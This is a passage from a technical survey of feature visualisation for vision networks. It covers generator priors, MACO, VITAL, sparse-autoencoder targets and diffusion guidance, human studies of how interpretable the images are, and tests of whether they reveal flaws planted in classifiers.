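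Evidence is mixed on whether single units are more interpretable than random directions. *Feature Visualization* cites Szegedy and colleagues, who found random directions just as meaningful, and Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who found units interpretable more often than random directions. In the article's own results, random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than units did. This is weak evidence, because the article gives no count and shows hand-picked directions. If it is right, units do have some special significance, but looking only at them would miss much of what the network represents.

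The harder problem is choosing the directions, since there are infinitely many. In 2017 the article reported having "almost no clue" how to do it. Researchers have since found ways to derive directions from data or text. Fel and colleagues split a network's activation patterns into a small number of recurring components and synthesised an image for each. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) computes a direction from a phrase such as "vibrant blue plumage", moves a photograph's features along it and synthesises an image with the new features. In the examples shown, the colours and feather-like structures became more prominent. Sparse autoencoders, covered in the next section, learn thousands of directions from a network's activations without phrases.

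## Learned image priors and larger networks

Blurring, total variation and Fourier scaling suppress noise, but they contain almost no information about what photographs look like. In 2016, researchers began using image priors that a second network learned from photographs. The resulting pictures are far more realistic, but it is harder to tell which network a detail comes from. Partly for that reason, other researchers kept the prior weak and looked for other ways to make gradient ascent work on deep networks and transformers.

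### Searching in the code space of a generator

A generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers, the code y, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, changed the code instead of the pixels. They looked for

ŷ = arg max over y of [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

where a is the activation of the chosen unit and λ is 0.005. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the pixels, as before, and then on through the generator to the code. Any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot draw drops out on the way, including most of the noise.

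A tiny generator shows both the benefit and the drawback. Let the code be a single number y and let G(y) = (y, y), so both pixels always have the same value. In the small network from the first section, the weighted sum in h₂ is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its pixel gradient is (1, 1), so its code gradient is 1 + 1 = 2, and ascent correctly raises both pixels. The weighted sum in h₁ is x₁ − x₂. Its pixel gradient is (1, −1), so its code gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Since h₁ is 0 for every image this generator can produce, ascent cannot show what h₁ detects.

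Two members of the group had trained the real generator earlier. It reconstructs a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The training rewarded reconstructions that matched the original's pixels, matched its activations in another layer, and led a discriminator to classify them as real photographs. During ascent, Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within its usual range for real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

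Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave whole objects. One number in a fully connected code can affect the whole image, but one in a convolutional code controls only a small patch, so gradient ascent has to adjust many numbers together to draw a single robin.

### Sampling with a classifier, a prior and noise

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, put the method in probabilistic terms. By Bayes' rule, the images of class c have the distribution

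p(x | c) ∝ p(x) p(c | x)

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images and p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for the class. The gradient of the logarithm is a sum of two terms, which leads to the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ ∂log p(c | xₜ)/∂xₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term makes the image more like photographs in general, the ε₂ term raises the class probability, and the last term adds random noise so that the process produces different images.

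Earlier methods are special cases. Unregularised ascent uses step sizes (0, 1, 0), so it treats all images as equally likely and produces the unrecognisable images described above. Decay corresponds to (λ, 1, 0) with a Gaussian prior.

A learned prior needs an estimate of ∂log p(x)/∂x, and a denoising autoencoder can supply one. This is a network R trained to remove Gaussian noise of variance σ² from its input. When σ is small,

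∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

so the correction that the network makes points towards more probable images. Suppose that a pixel's values have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The best estimate of the clean value is x/1.01, and the formula gives −0.99x. The true derivative is −x.

An autoencoder for pixels modelled photographs poorly, and the process moved slowly from one image to another. Nguyen and colleagues therefore applied the rule to the generator's code:

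yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ε₁(R(yₜ) − yₜ) + ε₂ ∂log p(c | G(yₜ))/∂yₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

Here ε₁ absorbs σ². In the best version, R generates an image from a code and then encodes that image again. The step sizes were 10⁻⁵, 1 and 10⁻¹⁷, so there was practically no noise. In theory, the sizes of the two gradient steps are linked, but Nguyen and colleagues found that tuning them separately worked better, so their images are only loosely samples from p(x | c). Raising ε₁ made the images more generic and less specific to the class.

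The new version produced much more varied images than the older method, which had nearly always shown "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, in close-up against a green background. For a hidden unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector, the new version produced human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. These objects suggest that the unit may respond to more than faces, a useful hypothesis that a search for typical faces would have missed.

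### Which network a detail comes from

The formula for p(x | c) also shows what is wrong with learned priors. Suppose an image consists of an object u and a background v, and the classifier responds only to the object. Then

p(u, v | c) ∝ p(u) p(c | u) p(v | u)

and the background comes entirely from p(v | u), the prior's knowledge of which backgrounds go with which objects. A lawn mower will probably stand on grass whether or not the classifier responds to grass.

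Nguyen and colleagues suggested that if an image synthesised for "lawn mower" contains grass, the unit has more likely learned to respond to grass. This inference is reasonable for ascent on pixels but weak for a generator that has learned from photographs of lawns, which could add the grass itself. Removing the grass and measuring the activation again would be a better test.

They checked whether the realistic look of their images came from the generator. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half made from altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator as before, the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. The generator had learned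 from normal photographs, so these faults must have come from the classifiers.

The images for "school bus" rarely showed a whole bus, and only 2% of the training photographs showed one in a standard view. In a second experiment, on layout, Nguyen and colleagues moved that 2% into a separate class and retrained the network. The image for the new class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows.

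This is good evidence that a classifier can override the generator on overall layout, colour and sharpness, but weaker evidence that it can do so on local details such as a patch of grass. The generator can also hide what a unit responds to. It drew faces badly even for units that respond to faces, and total variation did better there. Its images were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, perhaps because the generator suits CaffeNet or because gradients deteriorate in deeper networks. Either way, a poor image of a ResNet unit may reveal little about the unit.

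### Fixing the Fourier magnitude

Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators because they think the generator's contribution can't be separated from the network's. But the 2017 method, which combines Fourier scaling with random transformations, often fails on deep ResNets and vision transformers because the scaling only delays fine patterns. Deeper networks also need more and stronger transformations, and Fel and colleagues report that no number of transformations is enough for modern architectures.

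Their method, MACO, makes the limit on fine patterns absolute. It writes each Fourier coefficient as a magnitude and a phase,

X(f) = r(f) exp(iφ(f))

fixes r(f) at its average over ImageNet photographs, and optimises only φ(f). For a single wave r cos(2πfx + φ), changing φ slides the wave along the image, while r sets its height. Ascent can line up waves to form an edge or an eye, but however long it runs, it cannot make a fine wave higher than it is in an average photograph. The motivation comes from experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase.

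The procedure takes 256 steps and needs two transformations. One adds uniform noise, and the other crops a random region, on average a quarter of the image, and enlarges it. A mask then hides the areas where the gradient stayed small throughout the run. A step like this is useful because fixing the magnitudes also fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, so the whole image cannot fade to a plain background.

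Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method. The table's first measure is the distance between these images and real images of the class, computed in the network's own layers. Lower is better for this distance and for FID. The last column is the average accuracy of six other classifiers on the images.

| Network | Method | Distance from real images | FID | Accuracy of other classifiers |
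|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 230.7 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier scaling | 1,815 | 250.3 | 40% |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 241.7 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier scaling | 1,817 | 257.8 | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 312.7 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier scaling | 1,837 | 318.2 | 38% |

MACO scores best in every comparison, though its lead in FID is small. The fixed magnitude may not be the reason. In a separate test on FlexiViT, removing MACO's crops and noise raised its FID from 208.1 to 324.5, which is worse than the 312.5 for Fourier scaling without transformations. The choice of transformations may therefore explain much of the improvement, and the comparison doesn't include Fourier scaling with MACO's crops.

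A drawback of the constraint is that the images for a unit that detects clear sky and a unit that detects fine stripes have exactly the same energy at every frequency. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, and that their measures would penalise such an image.

### Ascent at several resolutions

Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker's *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) also uses no generator. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to assign similar vectors to an image and its caption. Gradient ascent changes an image until its vector matches that of a chosen text. The image is a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single pixel to full size, and the ascent adjusts them all at once.

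Optimising an image as a sum of components at several resolutions favours coarse structure, much as Fourier scaling does. Take a row of four pixels, written as the sum of one value for the whole row, two values for its halves and four for the single pixels. If the pixel gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), the components have gradients of 4, 2 and 1, and a step of size η changes every pixel by 7η. If the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), it cancels in the two coarser components, and each pixel changes by only η. The components contain no information about objects, so any object in the result must come from CLIP. However, CLIP learned from captions, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier may contain less information about objects.

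### Matching the activations of photographs

Maximising an activation favours images that repeat the same pattern. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) therefore drops this objective and optimises an image so that each channel's activations have the same distribution as in a set of reference images. These are either random photographs from a class or the image patches that most activate a hidden unit.

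VITAL sorts the activations in each image and compares those of equal rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 at four positions in the new image, and 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 in the reference. Pairing the largest with the largest, and so on down, gives targets of 0.8, 0, 0.4 and 0.2. Every difference is 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.01. If ascent had pushed all four activations to 0.9, the error would be 0.39. The loss therefore discourages repetition but still lets the channel's pattern appear anywhere in the image.

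For hidden units, matching activations alone would also copy irrelevant background. In one example, reference images for a unit that detects ears also strongly activated a background channel. VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, and matches the products. Generating an image for a class takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and generating one for a hidden unit takes two to three minutes.

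The next table includes DeepInversion, an older method for generating class images that also uses feature statistics and does not work on vision transformers. "Own accuracy" is how often the studied network assigns the image to the intended class, and "CLIP accuracy" is how often CLIP does.

| Network | Method | Own accuracy | FID | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
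| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | Fourier scaling | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 126.3 | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 947.0 | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier scaling | 25.3% | 990.5 | 1.7% |

CLIP's accuracy on real photographs was 69.1% for the ResNet50 comparison and 64.8% for ViT-L-16, so VITAL's images are about as recognisable to CLIP as photographs. The other two measures are less informative. ResNet50 averages each channel over the image before its final linear layer, so an image that matches the last block's channel distributions for correctly classified photographs will get nearly the same logits. High accuracy is therefore almost guaranteed. FID also compares feature statistics, which is close to what VITAL optimises.

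MACO's scores in Görgün and colleagues' test are surprisingly low. ResNet50 classified only 29% of its MACO images correctly, whereas in Fel and colleagues' test, other networks recognised 91% of those made for ResNetV2. The tests used different networks, but also different settings, such as image size, which was 512 × 512 pixels for Fel and colleagues and 224 × 224 for Görgün and colleagues. MACO's results probably depend a good deal on such settings.

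A more basic objection to the class images is that the standard objective omits the class's own logit, so two units with the same reference photographs would get the same picture, whatever their weights. The picture shows which features the class's photographs produce in the network, and some of these may have no effect on the decision. The relevance weights largely address this for hidden units. Using them, Görgün and colleagues found that the class "pineapple" relied on channels that respond to groups of fruit, which are common in its training photographs.

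### Sparse-autoencoder features as targets

All these methods still need a target, and single units often respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for better directions. Its encoder turns a layer's activation vector v into a vector z, which is usually longer and mostly zeros, and its decoder D reconstructs v from z. A common training loss is

‖v − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. This penalty encourages the autoencoder to describe each image with only a few entries, called features. Since the encoder is differentiable, ascent on a feature works exactly like ascent on a unit.

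*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this for a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, with L2 and total variation penalties and random transformations. Gradient ascent on the feature most typical of golf balls produced round objects with a dimpled texture. Flovik then changed the network's final weights to suppress chosen features. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature, which both churches and petrol pumps activated, hurt accuracy on petrol pumps but not on churches, a difference that even a clear picture of a tower would not have revealed.

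Choosing better targets may matter most for transformers. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used integrated gradients to find the six units that contributed most to each prediction. They synthesised one MACO image for the six together and checked whether the network gave it the same class as the photograph. For a vision transformer, the classes matched 11% of the time with ordinary units and 99% with sparse-autoencoder features. For a second transformer, the features raised the match rate from 8% to 89%. In convolutional networks they lowered it, from 92% to 83% for ResNet-50.

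Both versions used MACO, so much of the trouble with these transformers seems to come from what the ascent maximises, not only from high-frequency noise. The test shows that the images keep the information the network needs for its decision, but people may still be unable to interpret them.

Yamauchi and colleagues also matched the images with short descriptions. When the network misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, the best matches included "slender antennae", which suggested that the network had mistaken twigs for limbs. But language models had written the candidate descriptions for the two class names, so the candidates were bound to include phrases about insects. Covering the twigs would be a simple way to test this explanation.

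### Guiding a diffusion model

In May 2026, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* made a general argument against hand-made constraints. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s is a feature's activation and R a regulariser, gives the most probable image under

π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x))

A regulariser acts as an implicit prior over images, but it describes photographs poorly. The most probable image under a prior can also be unlike a typical one. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each of the 154,587 values in a 227 × 227 colour image, the most probable image is all zeros, but samples typically have a norm of about 393 and almost none are close to zero.

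The paper proposes to describe a feature by a whole distribution of images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, it takes the one closest to the distribution p of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where β depends on the chosen level. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 2. With β = 2, the shares become 43%, 32% and 26%. Strong activations become much more common, but weaker ones do not vanish, as they would if one kept only images above a threshold.

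The method uses a diffusion model in place of p. The model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, estimating the clean image x̂₀ at each step. The method adds a multiple of β∇s(x̂₀) to every step. This resembles the update rule in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, but uses a diffusion model as the prior and a feature's activation in place of the log-probability.

The experiments compared the new method with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, trained on the vision model DINOv3. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that strongly activate the feature. All three methods reached similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The new method scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for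 DiffExplainer. On NRQM, another automatic quality measure, it scored about the same as DiffExplainer (6.78 against 6.75) and higher than MACO (4.49). Human raters found the new method's images the clearest.

These scores measure how good and how clear the images look, so they favour a strong prior. In another experiment in the same paper, guidance towards a text prompt changed the image's content completely while one feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different images can evidently activate a feature about equally, so something other than the feature, such as the prior or the prompt, must determine which one is produced.

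The argument against hand-made regularisers is convincing if the question is how a feature behaves on natural images, but a user who wants to know what else might activate the feature needs a weaker prior. According to the paper, one limitation of its prior is that it may miss evidence that looks unnatural but that the model relies on. Using the prior is also slower and takes more memory than ordinary gradient ascent.

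### Uses in biology and pathology

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. The network distinguished healthy neurons from neurons with one of three kinds of mutation with about 90% accuracy. Some of its channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two structures inside cells, but sparse-autoencoder features separated them. Gradient ascent on these features produced images of both structures clustered around the nucleus.

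Biologists can recognise that arrangement, which is encouraging, but the network's three input channels were stains for nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes, so the images could hardly have shown anything else. The autoencoder used to produce the images also left 72% of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained, although a simple classifier using its features reached 88% accuracy. The images may therefore leave out much of what the network represents.

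Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, studied a vision transformer for tissue slides. For each of nine types of colorectal tissue, they synthesised an image by optimising its Fourier coefficients for 8,192 steps to raise the logit for that type, without using a generator. Four pathologists then labelled real and synthetic images. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for real images and 0.31 for synthetic ones. Distinct tissues remained recognisable, but similar cancers, such as those of the colon and the rectum, were hard to tell apart.

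Gustav and colleagues also made activation atlases by arranging the activations of many real image patches on a map, averaging them within each grid cell, and synthesising an image for each average. Agreement on these images was 0.58 for tissue types, 0.82 for broad groups of cancers and 0.11 for finer subtypes. Classes overlapped on the map mostly where pathologists also disagreed about real slides. This suggests that the same distinctions are also hard for the network, though agreement between pathologists doesn't establish that an image is faithful. A blurred distinction in a class image could come from the network or the synthesis.

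### Text inputs

In a language model, moving a token's embedding freely along the gradient usually produces a vector that doesn't match any token, so a common alternative uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens. If g is the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to a token's embedding e, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ should change the activation by about g · (e′ − e). With g = (2, 1) and e = (1, 0), a candidate at (0, 3) has an estimated effect of −2 + 3 = 1, and one at (2, 1) has an estimated effect of 3. The linear estimate is often wrong because these jumps are large, so the procedure runs the model on the candidates with the highest estimates, keeps the best one and repeats. Without a prior, the result tends to be gibberish, much like a noisy image. Adding the log-probability that a language model gives the text makes it more readable, but some of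 the words may come from the prior.

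## Testing whether a synthesised image shows what the unit does

A synthesised image is useful if someone who has seen it can predict how the unit will respond to other images. Neither a high activation nor a natural look guarantees this, so researchers have tested it in experiments with people. They have also compared how a network processes synthetic images and photographs, and tested whether synthetic images help people find flaws planted in a network.

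### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to measure this for hidden channels. They made synthetic images for GoogLeNet with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, and used photographs as a baseline. Their design is easy to repeat:

1. Choose channels from many layers. The first experiment used 45, of which 36 were random and nine hand-picked because they looked interpretable.
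2. Rank the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by the channel's average activation.
3. Show the participant nine examples with very high activations and nine with very low ones. Use synthetic images in one block of trials, photographs in another and no examples in a third.
4. Next to the examples, show two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking. Ask which one activates the channel more, and how confident the participant is.
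5. Mix in a few trials with an obvious answer, in which the new photographs are copies of examples, to check that participants are paying attention.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. A second experiment used 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of them without such experience. It also varied the number of examples.

| Experiment | Examples | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
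|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine high and nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine high and nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One high | 64% | 73% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people who saw no examples scored close to that. If participants either know the answer or guess, the 82% accuracy with synthetic images means they knew it in 64% of trials, and the 92% with photographs means they knew it in 84%. So synthetic images carry information about hidden channels, but photographs carry more. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average.

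Experts did no better than other participants. The hand-picked channels were not significantly easier than the random ones, which is some evidence against the suspicion that published pictures look interpretable only because researchers select them. However, the comparison included only nine hand-picked channels.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible, so their numbers are closer to an upper bound than to a typical result. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the ranking, so telling them apart requires only a rough idea of what the channel detects. The example photographs also had an advantage over the synthesised images because they were the same kind of image as the ones in the question. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how a network handles natural images. That is fair if the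 network will only ever process such images, but less so if the aim is to find out what else might activate a channel.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

*Feature Visualization* argues for synthesis mainly on the grounds that it separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. The two-photograph test can't show whether synthesis does this, because participants can do well by knowing only what accompanies the cause. In the earlier example, the top photographs for a blue-sky detector also contain aeroplanes. A participant who mistakes it for an aeroplane detector will usually still pick the right photograph, since that photograph probably contains an aeroplane too.

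Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the argument more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered part of it with a 90 × 90 pixel square, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They tried every position and kept two copies, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw the original and both copies, and had to choose the copy with the higher activation. In the example above, someone who thought the channel detected aeroplanes would choose the copy with the aeroplane in view, and would be wrong if covering the sky reduced the activation more.

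Fifty online workers completed 18 such trials in each of five conditions. They were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no examples. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The only significant differences were between no examples and the other four conditions. Two of the researchers also did the task and were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the workers.

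Even the seven-point gain over no examples is less impressive than it seems. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63% accuracy without any knowledge of the channel, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square covers the area with the least contrast.

Only this experiment bears on the causal argument, and it found no evidence for it. However, the result for the blurred photographs suggests that the task may not be very sensitive. Those photographs marked the patch that mattered most to the channel, so they contained the causal information that synthetic images are supposed to provide, yet they helped participants no more than ordinary photographs did. The square also covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, so it is too large to distinguish, for example, a channel that responds to a dog's eye from one that responds to the whole face. Zimmermann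 and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. A more precise test would use photographs in which the suspected cause and the feature that usually accompanies it are far apart, and would cover each exactly.

*Feature Visualization* also describes flexibility as an advantage of synthesis. For instance, researchers can examine how an image would have to change to also activate a second unit, or track how the image that most activates a unit changes during training. Neither experiment tests these uses.

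### Networks of different size and age

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and larger networks might have units that are easier to interpret, perhaps because they have enough units for each feature to have its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks. These networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers picked 84 units from each network, drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it. At least 63 online workers per network passed the quality checks, and 30 people saw each unit.

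With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did substantially better with synthetic images than the standard ResNet-50, though photographs were still more helpful.

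The comparison between networks is less reliable for synthetic images than for photographs. Researchers had tuned the synthesis method for GoogLeNet, which may partly explain why GoogLeNet did well. To reduce this bias, Zimmermann and colleagues set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network. They left transformers out of the synthetic-image comparison because they knew of no generally accepted way to synthesise images for transformers.

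Their most important result may come from a slightly harder version of the question. The original used the photographs with the most extreme activations in ImageNet. For two versions of ResNet-50, they replaced these with photographs from around the 1st and 99th percentiles of activation and left the examples unchanged. Accuracy with synthetic images dropped almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of others do. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign of the separate peaks for different kinds of image that would have made the harder question unfair. It seems that the examples describe a unit's most extreme responses and little of its ordinary behaviour.

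The study tests only single units, so it can't show whether combinations of units, such as sparse-autoencoder features, would be easier to interpret. Measuring every unit is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that people can solve the task by elimination. If the low-activation examples show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, someone with no idea what the unit detects can still choose the other photograph correctly. The paper proposes replacing the high-activation examples with uninformative images as a control. If the task measures only understanding of the unit, accuracy should then fall to 50%. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the low-activation examples had been important to their decisions. But elimination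 cannot explain all of the accuracy, which was still 64% with a single synthetic image and no low-activation examples.

### Human tests of newer methods

Better images might improve results in these tests. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared the older method with MACO, which fixes the Fourier magnitudes, by asking people which of two images would activate a unit more strongly. Accuracy with the older method's images did not differ significantly from accuracy with no such images. Participants also found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet50 and VGG16.

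Görgün and colleagues, who developed VITAL, ran a study with 58 participants and three tasks. Participants rated how well a synthetic image matched a given word, rated how well it matched photographs that strongly activated a hidden unit, and described an image in their own words. VITAL's images did better than MACO's, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher on the description task.

As Görgün and colleagues point out, the word in the first task reveals the answer, so describing an image without a prompt is the most informative of these tasks. The second task favours VITAL because VITAL optimises an image to match the activations that such photographs produce. None of the three tasks requires a prediction about the network, so they test whether people can recognise what an image shows, but not whether the unit responds to it. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test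 based on the earlier experiments, and VITAL again did best.

### The path through the network

Two inputs can produce the same activation through different hidden units. The small network from the first section has a score of 6 at (2, −1), where only h₁ is on, and also at (1.5, 1.5), where only h₂ is on. If all real inputs resembled (1.5, 1.5), an image synthesised at (2, −1) would raise the score but not show how the network normally produces it.

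Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this idea into a test. They synthesised images for GoogLeNet's classes and passed them through the network along with photographs. In each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled this correlation so that 1 corresponds to the correlation between two photographs of the same class and 0 to the correlation between photographs of different classes. If those two correlations were 0.30 and 0.20, a synthetic image with a correlation of 0.21 would score 0.1.

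The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. A synthetic image for a class activated these layers about as differently from photographs of that class as a photograph of something else would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but argue that a good one should match photographs in the layers that respond to complex patterns and parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

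This is good evidence that the images reach their high activations in an unusual way, but the conclusion is probably too broad. The score counts every unit in a layer, including those that respond to the background. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because they contain sky, so an image that correctly left out the sky would score lower. Weighting each unit by its influence on the class, as VITAL does during synthesis, would make the test fairer. However, backgrounds alone seem unlikely to push the score almost to 0.

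*Feature Accentuation* (2024) avoids much of the problem by starting from a photograph and strengthening the chosen feature in it. Its images correlated with photographs of the class more strongly than those photographs did with each other. Some of this correlation arises because a modified photograph keeps much of its original content. The paper therefore also tested people, who extrapolated to new cases better on average with these images than with other explanations (p = 0.021).

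### Inferring a function from its maximum

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what anyone could learn from a perfect visualisation. In their theory, every pixel value and activation lies between 0 and 1, and the user has the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. They ask how well the user can then predict the activation for any other image.

A user can always guess that a new image's activation is halfway between the lowest and highest activations. If these are 0 and 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if the user knows that the function is piecewise linear or never falls as its inputs rise. The user cannot even be sure of telling whether the new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

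Different functions of a single pixel x can have identical visualisations. Suppose one function is x, and another is 0.1x up to x = 0.9 and then climbs steeply to 1 at x = 1. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are the same. At x = 0.8, however, the first function is 0.8 and the second is only 0.08.

With two or more pixels, the problem affects even linear functions. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they are 0.9 and 0.1. They share these extremes because each pixel is limited separately. If the limit applies to the norm of the whole image, as in Erhan and colleagues' original method, the image that maximises a linear unit has the same pattern as its weights. The maximum and minimum activations then give the bias and the size of the weights, so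 the visualisation determines the function. Changing the limit doesn't solve the problem for deep networks in general, because they can behave in many ways away from their maximum.

The theorems cover the worst case over all functions of a given type and all possible images, including noise. Activations may be easier to predict for trained networks and photographs, and Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted activations at the extremes fairly well. But the drop almost to chance at the 99th percentile suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

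Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

### Finding planted flaws

When researchers plant a flaw in a network, they know the correct interpretation in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a ResNet50 to make 12 specific mistakes, each with its own trigger. For example, a small smiley face pasted into any photograph made the network classify it as a bullfrog, and a fork in the scene made it classify the image as a cicada about 31% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole image, such as by giving it the texture of elephant skin. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by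 only 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues then synthesised images for the wrong answers with nine methods, and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. One hundred people saw the images from each method, and another hundred saw those from all nine together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged below 50% correct with every single method, and no method worked for the style triggers. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, though not by a significant margin.

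Four of the nine methods were versions of feature visualisation. The two that used Fourier coefficients showed no convincing sign of success. But maximising the wrong answer's logit was among the best methods when a small network generated the image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Both approaches targeted the same logit, so the information was in the network, and whether people could see it depended on how the researchers parameterised the image. A synthesised image that does not show a feature is therefore poor evidence that the unit does not respond to that feature.

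Visualising ten hidden units that contributed strongly to the wrong answer was less effective than visualising the wrong answer's logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together usually represent a trigger, and that images for single units add irrelevant detail. The other successful methods, which came from research on adversarial attacks, synthesised patches that cause the mistake when pasted into photographs.

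The test was small, with twelve flaws and a multiple-choice survey. Casper and colleagues warn that real errors may be harder to find, because planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects. The task was also easier than it would be in practice because the trigger appeared on a list of eight options. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) added four flaws without such a list. The organisers kept the triggers, which included a spoon and a carrot, secret until entrants had submitted their guesses.

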